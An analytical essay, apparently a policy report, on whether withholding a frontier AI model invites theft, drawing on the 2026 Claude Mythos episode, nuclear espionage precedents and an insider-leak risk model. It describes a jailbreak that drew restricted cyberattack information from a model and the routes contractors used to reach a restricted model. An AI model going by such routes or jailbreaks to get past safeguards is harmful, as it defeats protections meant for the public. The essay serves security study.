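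Both describe the loss of alternatives that makes theft more tempting. IDC's complaint adds a defensive motive, since a state might want the model to find flaws in its own systems before someone else exploited them. None of the commentators proposed stealing Mythos, and published opinion is weak evidence of what an intelligence service concluded in private.

### The undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026

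Later in the year, American agencies and companies tried to reveal far less. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, but did not name the companies, identify the affected methods or describe what had been found.

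The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance listed several cryptographic methods to remove, some widely used to secure websites and sign software. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken them.

Outsiders could not tell whether the warning referred to theoretical results Anthropic had published two days earlier on lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the new post-quantum standards. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms, which were already in use. He would not name them or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, according to Martin (2026), in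 *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, listed three possible explanations in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. Someone might have found a new attack on the mathematics behind current encryption, a more efficient attack for quantum computers, or a better way of correcting errors in quantum computers. He said nothing public made any of these more or less plausible. The first would be fairly serious if the attack ran efficiently on ordinary computers, while the other two would still require a quantum computer that nobody has yet built.

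On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

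The companies evidently withheld the methods because anyone who had them could begin developing an attack. They did not explain why they withheld the dates. A rival might be able to work out from the dates which generation of model made the discovery, and so how far behind its own models were.

The companies also had reasons to speak. They said finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that American laboratories were not the only ones doing this research. They planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe the problem as how to warn the public without causing panic or helping adversaries.

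Neither company described this as a pause, but a rival could learn much the same things from it. Two named companies had unreleased models that could find weaknesses in encryption, an ability that would interest any intelligence service. The companies had found such weaknesses separately, which suggested that another laboratory with a good enough model could do it too. The migration date indicated roughly how long at least some targets would remain exposed.

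A spy could now steal either the model's weights or its findings from each company. The weights would be much more useful, because the model might find other weaknesses. But a mathematical method may fit in a few pages, so limits on copying speed would do almost nothing to protect the findings.

### What each policy costs

A developer that pauses can describe the model and its dangers in detail, announce the pause and little else, or keep the whole matter secret.

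A full announcement gives rivals the most information about what to build or steal, but it also lets outsiders check the claim. For example, before Anthropic published its lattice papers, rumours had circulated for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Once the papers were public, cryptographers could examine the attack and explain that it was not practical.

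Even a claim that comes with a proof needs this scrutiny. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes how the company forged a proof by exploiting flaws in Google's checking program. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* reports that the faulty system could even certify an attack that used none of the computationally demanding operations such an attack needs. Google corrected the program after outsiders found the flaws. A company that only declares its model too dangerous to release gives outsiders nothing comparable to test.

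An announcement without details tells a thief what to target but leaves defenders guessing at the danger. After the December warning, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply that week, and shares in security companies rose. The companies behind the discoveries were also soon identified. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the Financial Times reported the source on 3 December, the day after the agencies' warning.

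Still, the December announcement was useful because the remedy already existed and defenders could act without the details. An organisation can replace its old encryption without knowing exactly what is wrong with it. A warning about Mythos without details would have achieved much less, since software makers cannot repair flaws that nobody has shown them.

Secrecy gives a thief the least help while it lasts, but it harms others, mainly people outside the company. They cannot judge whether the danger is real, whether the pause is justified or whether the company protects the weights well enough. Defenders get no warning, so if a laboratory in another country makes the same discovery, they will have lost months they could have used to prepare. If the secret leaks, the rival learns of the model anyway, perhaps before the developer has strengthened its security.

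A developer can reduce these drawbacks by telling some people more than others. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the American government before the public heard of them, and Britain learned of them through classified channels. This warned some defenders without alerting every rival, but it also meant that more people knew the secret.

A pausing developer has good reason to publicly describe the kind of danger and let outsiders check its tests. It has much less reason to reveal where it keeps the weights, which employees can access them, or how long it expects the pause to last. Those details would help a thief but do little to help others prepare for the capability.

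## What happened when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos

On 26 March 2026, twelve days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, Fortune reported that a draft of the announcement was in an online data store that anyone could search, so Anthropic did not control what rivals first learned about the model or when. Over the next three months, outsiders used the model without permission, a Chinese think tank asked for access, and the American government forced the model's successor off the market. Of the events of 2026, this episode comes closest to testing whether withholding a model attracts people who want to get at it.

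### The draft in the open data store

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had separately located the draft. The store held close to 3,000 unpublished files, most of them discarded images and banners for the company's blog. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the publishing software made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, which Anthropic had apparently forgotten to do. The company closed the store after Fortune told it about the problem. It blamed "human error" and said the files did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data.

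Nobody obtained the model, but a foreign intelligence service could have learned a good deal from Anthropic's draft. Anthropic had written that Mythos was fully trained, expensive to run, not ready for general release, and "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It planned to start with a small group of users and to favour organisations that defend software. A spokesperson then confirmed that early customers were already testing the model, so any reader could tell that people outside Anthropic had access.

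Anthropic lost less than two weeks of secrecy to the leak, because it was about to publish most of the leaked information anyway. A developer that meant to keep a model secret for a year would have lost far more from the same mistake.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but held it back because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model to date, with a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. In testing, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks that used them. In one case it chained four browser flaws to escape the barriers that separate a web page from the rest of the computer. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and found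 a complete, working attack in the morning.

Anthropic limited Mythos access to members of Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Around 40 more organisations received access. Anthropic put up $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

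Mythos helped defenders find software flaws. Mozilla said it had used the model to find and patch 271 in its Firefox browser, and Anthropic found one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. But Anthropic chose the partners itself and left out CISA, although the NSA was already using the model.

Every partner also added people who could access the model. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people had access across the partner companies, so a leak "was bound to happen" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Suppose that 3,000 people can use a model and that each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of abusing or lending that access in a given month. The chance that at least one of them does so that month is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 50 people,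 it would be about 5%.

The partner list grew from roughly 50 organisations in April to 150 in June, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. The outsiders who gained access that April did not get it by joining the list.

### Two weeks of unauthorised use

On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people had been using Mythos since 7 April, the day it was announced. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord for finding out about unreleased AI models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, which seems to have provided part of the access. To get the rest, the group guessed where the model was hosted, using information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training services.

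The group showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. The source quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said the group had not used the model for hacking, and Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* relays a report that members were "building simple websites". Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence that its own core systems were affected.

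Four months later, in its August risk report, the company described an incident of its own. In April an outsider had told it that a few contractors at data-labelling companies, which pay people to write and grade examples for training, had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The contractors had then used models outside their assigned work. The flaw allowed access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, which was running without the classifiers that block biological weapons work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took model weights or accessed customer data.

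The summaries of the August report do not mention a Discord group, so it is unclear whether this was the same event.

| | Press reports | Anthropic's August account |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Members of a private forum, one of them employed by a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling companies |
| Where | A supplier's environment | A supplier's environment |
| How | A contractor's access and a guess at the model's location | A key obtained through a flaw in a data-collection platform |
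| Mythos in reach | From 7 April until at least about 21 April | About two weeks |
| Other models | One member claimed access to further unreleased models | Yes, outside the contractors' assigned work |
| How Anthropic learned | Not stated | A tip from outside, in April |

The two accounts very probably describe the same incident. A journalist's request for comment would count as a tip from outside, and 7 to 21 April is exactly two weeks. The two descriptions of the route are also compatible, since using a hosted model requires both its location and a key. Anthropic's report covered February to July, and rud.is separates only two access-control failures from the minor ones: the contractors' key and a lapse in filtering. If the forum's access was a separate incident, Anthropic gave little or no space to the most widely reported breach of the period, which seems unlikely.

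Fortune, following Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group still had access, which is hard to reconcile with a shutdown in 90 minutes. Bloomberg's source may have been describing the situation before Anthropic acted. In June, O'Brien (2026) wrote in *China may have accessed Mythos* that the group had access for two weeks before the company discovered the breach and cut it off, which agrees with the August account.

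If this was one incident, the route was open for several weeks but gave access to Mythos for only about two. If it had been open for four weeks when Anthropic closed it around 21 April, the contractors would have been inside by about 24 March, before both the accidental leak and the announcement. They would already have had a way in when Mythos, a more interesting model, became available through it. In that case, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos could not have prompted the break-in, though it may have encouraged the contractors to stay.

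The forum's interests support the same conclusion. A group that hunts for unreleased models will pursue one that is a week from launch as readily as one its developer has called too dangerous to sell. But withholding Mythos kept it unreleased, and so of interest to the group, for longer.

The harm a user could have done in two weeks depends mostly on how much they used the model. The blogger thezvi thought biological misuse was unlikely because Anthropic had reviewed the logs, and worried most about distillation. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it yields at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and measurably improves the imitator. Over two weeks, that is about 700 transcripts a day, which is easy for a program but not for a few hobbyists making websites by hand.

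Lindner told Fortune that if a random forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, and the inference is weaker than it sounds because the forum relied on a contractor's access, and a foreign service would have needed its own way in. But he was right that the people who talked to a journalist were curious amateurs. A spy in the same position would have kept quiet, and Anthropic learned of the access from somebody outside the company.

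### The suppliers

The same August report disclosed a much larger lapse involving Anthropic's suppliers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside workers grade the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The suppliers had vetted these workers, but Anthropic admitted that many suppliers could not have screened out even a relatively unsophisticated attacker. Such an attacker could probably have got a job at one, testing the models' defences.

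A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later ran another of its models over everything the workers had typed. That model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

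This lapse was unrelated to withholding Mythos, since it began eleven months earlier. It matters here because Anthropic's February report, written in the meantime, did not treat these platforms as a source of risk at all. A developer's own records may therefore be wrong about how many people can reach its withheld model. None of the April contractors needed to be on the list of people permitted to use Mythos, because they could reach it through their platform.

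The April contractors had unauthorised access, which Anthropic could end by cancelling a key. Copying the weights would have required getting past separate controls, and there is no sign in the supplier incidents that anyone tried.

### A request from China, then an order from Washington

A Chinese think tank requested access to Mythos, and Anthropic refused. The request is some evidence for the first premise, that withholding closes off options rivals would otherwise use, because it shows that people in China wanted the model and tried an open route first. It is very little evidence about theft, since a think tank is not an intelligence service and may want the model mainly to study it. Interest had not faded by August, when Stan (2026) reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that China championed open AI abroad while privately fearing one closed American model it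 could not use.

By then Anthropic had moved on to a newer model. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to vetted customers. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received an export control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the directive came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by turning the models off for all its customers.

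The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5, and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the matter with senior officials the day before the order. Accounts of what happened next conflict. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company was given 90 minutes to pull the model and had no earlier warning of a national security threat.

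Anthropic played down the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the company said other available models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all frontier model releases.

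The order was an odd way to guard against theft. Barring foreign staff would reduce the number of insiders, and a government might reasonably worry that a foreign state could put pressure on some of those staff. But nationality is a crude guide to who leaks. The rule would not stop an American contractor with a borrowed key, and it would take the models away from loyal foreign employees, perhaps including some who worked on the models' safeguards. Switching the models off for customers also did not delete the weights, which were still stored somewhere and could still be stolen.

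Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, warned that the directive could also discourage laboratories from being open with the government about their models. If so, officials would hear less about the models they most wanted to protect.

### The suspicion of Chinese access

On 13 June the news site Semafor reported that the White House had also acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). The claim came from one unnamed person. It was unclear how the White House had learned this, which organisation was involved or how it had gained access to the model. Anthropic replied that the White House had not brought up Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that it prohibits use of its products from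 within China.

The White House did not confirm the report, and Sacks's public explanation did not mention China. Accounts also differed on what kind of access was alleged. According to Fortune's summary of Semafor's reporting, the suspicion was that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak Amazon found. That would be misuse of a public product rather than a break-in to a restricted one.

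The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* relays a different explanation from the Washington Post and Wired. In this account, officials became alarmed because SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone company that officials suspected of having ties to China, had received Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing. If so, SK Telecom was an invited user and there was no break-in, so any fault would lie in how Anthropic chose its partners.

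FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated a roughly 20% chance that an entity with substantial links to China had meaningful access before the order. It was nearly certain that SK Telecom had used the model, but thought it highly questionable to call SK Telecom China-linked. It also suspected that the government's dispute with Anthropic had influenced the allegation. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Sacks denied any connection.

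The forecast is drawn from press reports and adds no new facts, but 20% seems a sensible probability for a claim with one anonymous source and several incompatible versions. The claim deserves attention at that probability, but 20% is far too low to treat the June episode as a known Chinese operation. None of the versions involves stolen weights.

### Nineteen days off the market

The government relented in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Lawfare, a publication on national security law, says both models returned on 1 July.

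For those 19 days, neither honest customers nor distillers could use Anthropic's best models. Losing Fable 5 made the alternatives to theft less valuable to an attacker, but other developers were making them more valuable at the same time. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* describes how GLM-5.2, a free Chinese model, matched the ability of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to work as an agent. OpenAI made its own hacking model more capable and less restricted, and that model beat Mythos 5 on important benchmarks. Anyone planning to steal Mythos 5 in late June had good reason to wait a few weeks to see what else came out.

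Anthropic also continued development, so the case is limited evidence about a true pause. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks, then sold a successor with stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic, the successor was a new model, so training had continued while Mythos Preview was restricted.

Continued development gives a thief less time to benefit from stolen weights, because they may soon fall behind what others can buy. The effect was uneven with Mythos. On the test of how well a model can replace Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3% two months later. A state that stole the April weights to do AI research would not have found them out of date in June. If Anthropic had stopped training, the weights would have kept their value even longer, at least until a rival caught up.

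The case supports some parts of the argument better than others. News of a restricted model immediately drew attention, and Anthropic's many suppliers gave outsiders a way to reach it. But the one confirmed intrusion was by curious people with no known state backing, and its first step probably came before the announcement. No one is known to have leaked the model because they objected to the restriction. An employee who did object had little reason to risk prison, since they could expect a general release of something similar within months.

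### How one could tell whether withholding caused the attempts

Attacks on AI companies were already rising, so counting the attempts to steal Mythos would not show whether withholding it invited more of them. Comparing Mythos with models that Anthropic was selling at the same time is more useful. As a hypothetical example, serious attempts on a developer's withheld model might rise from 20 in the three months before the announcement to 50 in the three months after, while attempts on its other models rise from 100 to 200. Attempts on the other models doubled, so about 40 attempts on the withheld model would be expected anyway. Withholding could account for the other 10, a quarter more than expected, rather than for the whole rise from 20 to 50.

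Even that would mix up two causes. Anthropic publicly described Mythos as extraordinary while refusing to sell it, so thieves may have responded to the praise rather than the withholding. Separating the two would require a model that its developer promoted just as heavily and then put on sale. Fable 5 comes close, but its launch was interrupted after three days.

That interruption, which took the model off sale for 19 days, is a flawed natural experiment on whether lack of access drives people to break in. If attempts on Anthropic's systems rose during the gap and fell back in July, that would seem to show that it does. But the government may have issued the order partly because it suspected an intrusion, in which case the attack caused the withdrawal. Nineteen days is also too short for an intelligence service to prepare a serious operation, though it is enough for a distiller to look for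 another account.

Better detection would also distort the count, because a company that has just declared a model dangerous watches it more closely and so finds more attacks even if their number stays the same. But Anthropic's own figures are low, as April showed, because it cannot report attacks it has not noticed. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes hackers' misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026 and reports no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. This suggests ordinary attackers used the models they could easily get. It is not evidence about attempts to copy the weights, and someone running a stolen copy would not appear in Anthropic's logs.

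Evidence from the attackers' side would be stronger. An intercepted order, a court case or a recruiter's message might show that an agency turned to theft because it could no longer buy or distil what it wanted. Such evidence tends to emerge late. The Soviet files on atomic espionage, for example, stayed closed for half a century. In the meantime, developers could publish monthly counts of attempts to steal model weights, with separate figures for models on sale and models held back. If attempts rose only for the withheld models, and the rise began after the announcement and ended with release, it would be hard to explain except as a result of the withholding.

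## Insiders who oppose a pause

Unlike outsiders, insiders already have a way to get at a withheld model. They are also the first to hear of a pause, and some will have spent years working on the model the company has just shelved. Whether a pause would make them leak depends on what they want and which kind of leak would achieve it.

An employee who publishes the weights gives them to everybody, including every intelligence service. Passing them secretly to one state helps only that state, but that state probably has the chips and staff to make full use of them. Giving them to a competitor is riskier, since the competitor would have to hide the stolen model from its own employees, its customers and the courts. An employee who changes jobs can legally bring a competitor much of the know-how. An employee can also tell a journalist or a regulator about the pause without taking the model. If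 the pause was secret, this alerts thieves to a target, but the developer still has the only copy of the weights.

### Why someone might leak

Insiders who believe in openness have the most direct reason to publish the model. Some people in AI think anyone should be free to download and run the best models, and a pause withholds one of those models from everyone.

An insider who fears a monopoly may want just one other country or company to have the model. The company looks like a monopolist if it keeps using the model for its own research while denying it to everyone else. If it has stopped using the model too, it gains little power from it, so there is less of a monopoly to break.

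Staff who hold shares have good reason to oppose a pause, because they lose money if it slows the company's growth. But publishing the weights would probably destroy much of their shares' remaining value, so most people with this motive will argue, lobby or resign instead. The dangerous exception is someone who secretly sells the weights to a buyer who will keep quiet.

People can also become attached to a model. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He published his conversations with it, and Google dismissed him. He did not leak the model's weights, but an employee who thought the company was about to delete a sentient being might do so.

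Cancelling a launch can give a whole team the same grievance at once, whereas grievances usually arise one at a time, from a missed promotion or a quarrel with a manager.

A state can recruit or coerce an employee who has no opinion about the pause, for example by exploiting the employee's debts or threatening relatives within its reach. But a pause helps a recruiter, who can offer an engineer who resents it a principled reason to do something the engineer might refuse to do for money.

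### Theodore Hall's fear of an American monopoly

The closest precedent is Theodore Hall. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, recruited him when he was an 18-year-old student at Harvard. He arrived at the project's Los Alamos laboratory in January 1944. According to the Nuclear Museum, he ran experiments for the implosion bomb, the type later dropped on Nagasaki.

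Hall joined a project meant to build the bomb before Germany did. By that summer the German army was retreating, and he began to fear that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union, then an American ally. The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* describes how he decided to help the Soviets build their own bomb to deter the United States from using its weapon.

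Hall volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union. In October 1944, while on leave in New York for his 19th birthday, he and his former Harvard roommate, Saville Sax, went looking for a Soviet agent. The agents they found were sceptical until Hall showed them information about the Manhattan Project. His first report covered the scientists at Los Alamos, their working conditions and the basic science of the bomb.

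Later that year Hall gave Sax a sheet of paper describing the implosion principle, in which explosives around a plutonium core squeeze it until it detonates. This was among the laboratory's most valuable secrets, because the simpler method, firing one piece of material into another, does not work with plutonium made in reactors. The Associated Press article *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years* summarises research by Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who concluded that Hall was the first to give the Soviets this principle. Hall passed on more details twice in 1945.

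Half a century later, Hall wrote that he had worried about "the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war. He especially feared that a fascist government might come to power in the United States and want to keep the monopoly.

Hall joined willingly and developed his motive within nine months, because the war had changed. A background check in 1943 could not have detected an intention he did not yet have, and the same is true of an AI researcher who is content until the company announces a pause. Better vetting might still have raised a warning. The army withdrew his clearance in 1946, partly because of left-wing publications he had received at Los Alamos, which overworked censors had missed.

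Several of Hall's colleagues shared his fear of a monopoly but acted on it differently. Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to share information about the project with the Soviets, and the FBI put him under surveillance for it. Joseph Rotblat left the project. Most people with this fear will probably do as Bohr and Rotblat did, but it takes only one person acting as Hall did to lose the secret.

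Hall's case is an imperfect precedent for a pause. The United States was building the bomb as fast as it could, so he was objecting to one country's power rather than to a halt. His reasoning applies best to a developer that withholds its model from the world while using it heavily inside the company.

### How Klaus Fuchs differed

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, gave the Soviet Union more information than Hall did, and in more technical detail. He had joined the German Communist Party in 1932, and he contacted Soviet intelligence soon after starting work on the British bomb project in 1941, when no country was close to having a bomb. Fuchs was loyal to a cause and would probably have passed on whatever secrets he had, so a pause would make little difference to someone like him.

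Money had little to do with Fuchs's spying. Time's *East Germany Return of the Traitor* puts his total payment at $280. But Fuchs was not completely different from Hall, because after his arrest he told a colleague that knowledge of atomic research should not belong to any one country.

Fuchs and Hall both set out to do much less than they did. In his 1950 confession, reproduced in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs said he had first meant only to tell the Soviets that work on a bomb was under way. When they asked for more, he agreed, and he later gave them the principle of the plutonium bomb's design, which he called the worst thing he had done. Hall wrote that he too had imagined one brief meeting to reveal that the project existed. An employee who intends only to tell an outsider about a pause could be drawn into revealing more in the same way, particularly if the outsider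 works for an intelligence service and the first disclosure was already a crime.

Albright and Kunstel estimate that Hall and Fuchs together brought the Soviet bomb forward by two to five years. Fuchs put his own contribution at a year or more. Other historians are less sure, since the pace of the Soviet programme depended mainly on its supply of uranium, and its leaders used the stolen designs largely to check their own scientists' work. The supply of chips could likewise limit the use of stolen weights. But the Soviets found the bomb plans more credible because they came from two spies who did not know about each other, while a state that receives a model can run it and see at once whether it works.

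A British court sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in prison, and he served nine. Hall never faced charges. American codebreakers identified him from intercepted Soviet cables, and the FBI questioned him in March 1951, more than six years after his first contact with the Soviets. Officials later said they could not prosecute without revealing that they had broken the code. The Nation finds this unconvincing and suggests that the Air Force protected Hall because his brother Edward was designing its missiles, though its evidence is mostly the timing of Edward's promotions.

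At least one colleague could have exposed Hall. In 1944 he told Roy Glauber, a friend at Los Alamos, that he had met a Soviet agent. When the FBI asked Glauber about it in 1966, Glauber denied knowing anything.

### LLaMA, Miqu and Linwei Ding

The two best-known leaks of AI weights seem to have been motivated more by enthusiasm than by protest. The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA was a mild case of a withheld model getting out, because Meta had restricted access partly to prevent misuse. The leaker asked for nothing in return, which is consistent with believing in openness or wanting to show off.

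In January 2024 an anonymous account posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, soon confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic" employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had already sent the weights to people outside the company, which a developer pausing for safety has no reason to do.

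The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, is an example of theft motivated by money and ambition. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He took no model weights, but the documents described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

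Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, saying he wanted to help China match international levels of computing power. He may have said this out of patriotism or just to strengthen his application.

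Ding was a careless spy. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that Ding had gone on "a marketing spree" in China. Even so, the FBI did not search his home until January 2024, about 20 months after his first uploads.

A jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge found too little evidence of that, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*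 (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports.

The trade-secret convictions stood, and each carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000.

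In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* describes them as his business network and reports that he is appealing his conviction.

The outcome is a fairly weak deterrent. An insider who published weights online without intending to help a foreign government would probably not meet the test for economic espionage either. Prosecutors would have to rely on lesser charges, like those for which Ding was sentenced to less than a year.

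None of these three cases was a protest against a pause, and there is no public record of such a case. No leak of weights came to light after OpenAI halted training in 2026 or cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. That is mildly reassuring, but there have been few pauses, and most were short. A secret transfer to a state might also stay hidden from the public, as Hall's spying did until 1995.

### When most of a company objects

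The best evidence that AI employees can act together comes from OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the board members who had dismissed him left.

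The revolt shows how quickly a workforce can turn on its board, but it provides little evidence about leaking. The dispute was about a person, and the board had not ordered a pause. Employees protested openly and under their own names. They could also threaten to join Microsoft, which was a stronger threat than a leak because Microsoft had offered them jobs and already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and publishing its models would have put that sale at risk.

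If a board orders an unpopular pause, staff may force it to reverse the decision before anyone leaks the model's weights. Staff who expect to succeed by threatening to resign have little reason to commit a crime. A leak is more likely if open protest has failed, or if secrecy made it impossible from the start.

The revolt also bears on how to estimate the chance of a leak, which follows the same arithmetic as misuse at Mythos's partner companies. If n people have access to the weights, and each independently has a chance q of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

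1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose that q, the chance that any one person with access leaks in a given year, is 0.1%. With 200 people, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18% a year. With 20 people it is about 2%. Nobody knows the true value of q, and the result depends heavily on it. With 200 people, the risk is 2% if q is 0.01% and 87% if q is 1%. The comparison between 200 people and 20 is more reliable than any of these percentages. As long as the risk is small, cutting the number of people with access to a tenth cuts the risk to about a tenth.

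The formula assumes that one person's decision to leak is unrelated to anyone else's. This is reasonable when the motive is a debt or a private quarrel, which affects people one at a time. It fails when a pause angers many people at once, as the dismissal of Altman did. Suppose a pause raises q tenfold, to 1%, for 50 of the 200 people. The chance of a leak that year then rises from 18% to 48%.

Long-run averages understate this danger. Suppose that nine years in ten are calm, with q at 0.1%, and that in the tenth an unpopular pause raises q to 1% for everyone. The average q is 0.19%, which would give a risk of 32% every year. But the risk is 18% in each calm year and 87% in the year of the pause. A developer that estimates insider risk from ordinary years will underestimate it most during an unpopular pause, when the developer has the most to lose.

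### Staff who want a pause

Refusing to pause can also anger people. A safety researcher who thinks the company is about to release something dangerous may feel obliged to act, and AI companies have employed many people with such views.

Leaking the weights would make little sense for most of these insiders, because they want fewer people to have the model. Someone determined to stop the model would do better to damage or delete it. They are more likely to tell outsiders what the company is doing. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. The signers accepted that companies could still protect their trade secrets.

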